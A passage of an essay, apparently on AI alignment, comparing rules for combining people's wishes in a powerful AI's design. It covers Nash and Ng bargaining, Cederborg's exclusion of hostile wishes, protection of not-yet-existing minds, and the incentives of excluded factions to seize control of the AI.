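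The test also can't exclude every wish whose fulfilment affects Steve. Almost everything people want uses resources that Steve could have used, so such a test would leave almost nothing to bargain over.

Some wishes harm people only as a side effect. Ann enjoys playing the drums at night and doesn't care whether Ben suffers. If someone had a hobby that was as bad for everyone else as the hell in the example, and valued it twice as much as harmless control, he would get 3.0% under Nash's rule with a lottery. He would have the same leverage as a punitive faction, but a filter on wishes about other people wouldn't affect him.

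A faction would usually gain nothing by restating a wish to harm others as a claim to resources. Fanatics who really want a cathedral get the same share as anyone else who wants a building, but an AI that can read their motives will ignore the wish if they want it only because it would leave the heretics homeless. The exception is someone who wants to leave all the galaxies untouched. If the default is an empty future, he can block everything. His wish need not be about any living person, so leaving out wishes to harm others may not exclude it.

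### Victims who don't exist yet

Cederborg's condition protects each person in the group whose wishes the AI combines. In his example of the fanatics, the lesser punishment is to torment newly created minds that the heretics care about. The condition excludes this because the fanatics do it to hurt the heretics. It doesn't exclude a sadist's wish to create suffering minds as an end in itself, since those minds are not yet in the group.

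What happens to outsiders then depends on whether the procedure counts other people's concern for them. Under Nash's rule with an empty future as the default, that concern can shrink a hell for outsiders to about a hundredth of its size. Cederborg's condition allows people to care about outsiders. Ng's rule would count the sadist's enjoyment but ignore the concern of people who never see the victims and whose own happiness doesn't suffer.

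Extending the condition to every mind that might exist in the future wouldn't protect a victim like OldSteve, whose creator designed him to approve of his own existence. To protect such minds, the AI would have to ignore their approval and count only concern for their wellbeing.

Yudkowsky would combine the wishes of all living people, including young children and uncontacted tribes, but not those of animals or the dead. He thinks that most people can agree on this boundary, and that the living can protect anyone else they care about. He includes powerless people partly because ignoring them would be a jerk thing to do and partly because they will be present in the future. Victims created later will also be present in the future, but giving them a vote in advance would reward whoever planned to create the most minds, and the creators would choose how those minds voted.

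### What the excluded can do about it

Cederborg's condition treats everybody alike, so deleting part of what someone wants need not give up the fairness that made bargaining attractive. Each person gives up their say over how others fare, except where they act out of concern for those others or with their approval, and gains a say over hostile wishes about themselves. A punitive person still keeps a vote and a share of resources. Yudkowsky's fallback is harsher, because it can remove almost everything a person wants and, in his own scenario, leaves the future to about a tenth of humanity.

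Dworkin defended a similar exclusion without claiming that people with such wishes contradict themselves. He considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because he thinks they matter less. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally is committed to rejecting that belief, and so can't count the Nazi's wish as if the question were open. Designers can use the same reasoning if they count everybody because everybody matters equally, but not if they do so only to avoid a fight.

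If the aim is to avoid a fight, it matters what people whose wishes are left out could do instead of accepting the result. Suppose the punitive person could try to seize control of the AI before anyone used it. Under Cederborg's condition he can expect 1% of resources, which is worth 0.005 to him, while seizing control would let him create a hell, which is worth 1 to him. Leaving aside what he might lose by fighting, he does better by trying if his chance of success is above 0.5%. If he got 3.0% of resources, he would need a chance above 1.5%. A harmless person with 1% would need a chance above 1%. If the punitive person valued only harm, the condition would leave him with nothing, and he would fight if he had any chance of success.

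Ignoring his wish inside the procedure doesn't make him less dangerous outside it, so the 99 might still choose to give him a larger share. Each of them would lose 0.02 if his share rose from 1% to 3.0%, and 101 if there were a hell, so the larger share is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a hell by more than about 0.02 percentage points. They would be responding to a real danger, whereas a lottery in the procedure gives leverage even to someone who could never have hurt them.

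Payments like this give people a reason to become dangerous. Those people would also stop being a danger once the AI was strong enough to prevent anyone from seizing it. Someone who expected this would have to act early, and a promise of later payment might not reassure him, because by then nobody would need to keep it.
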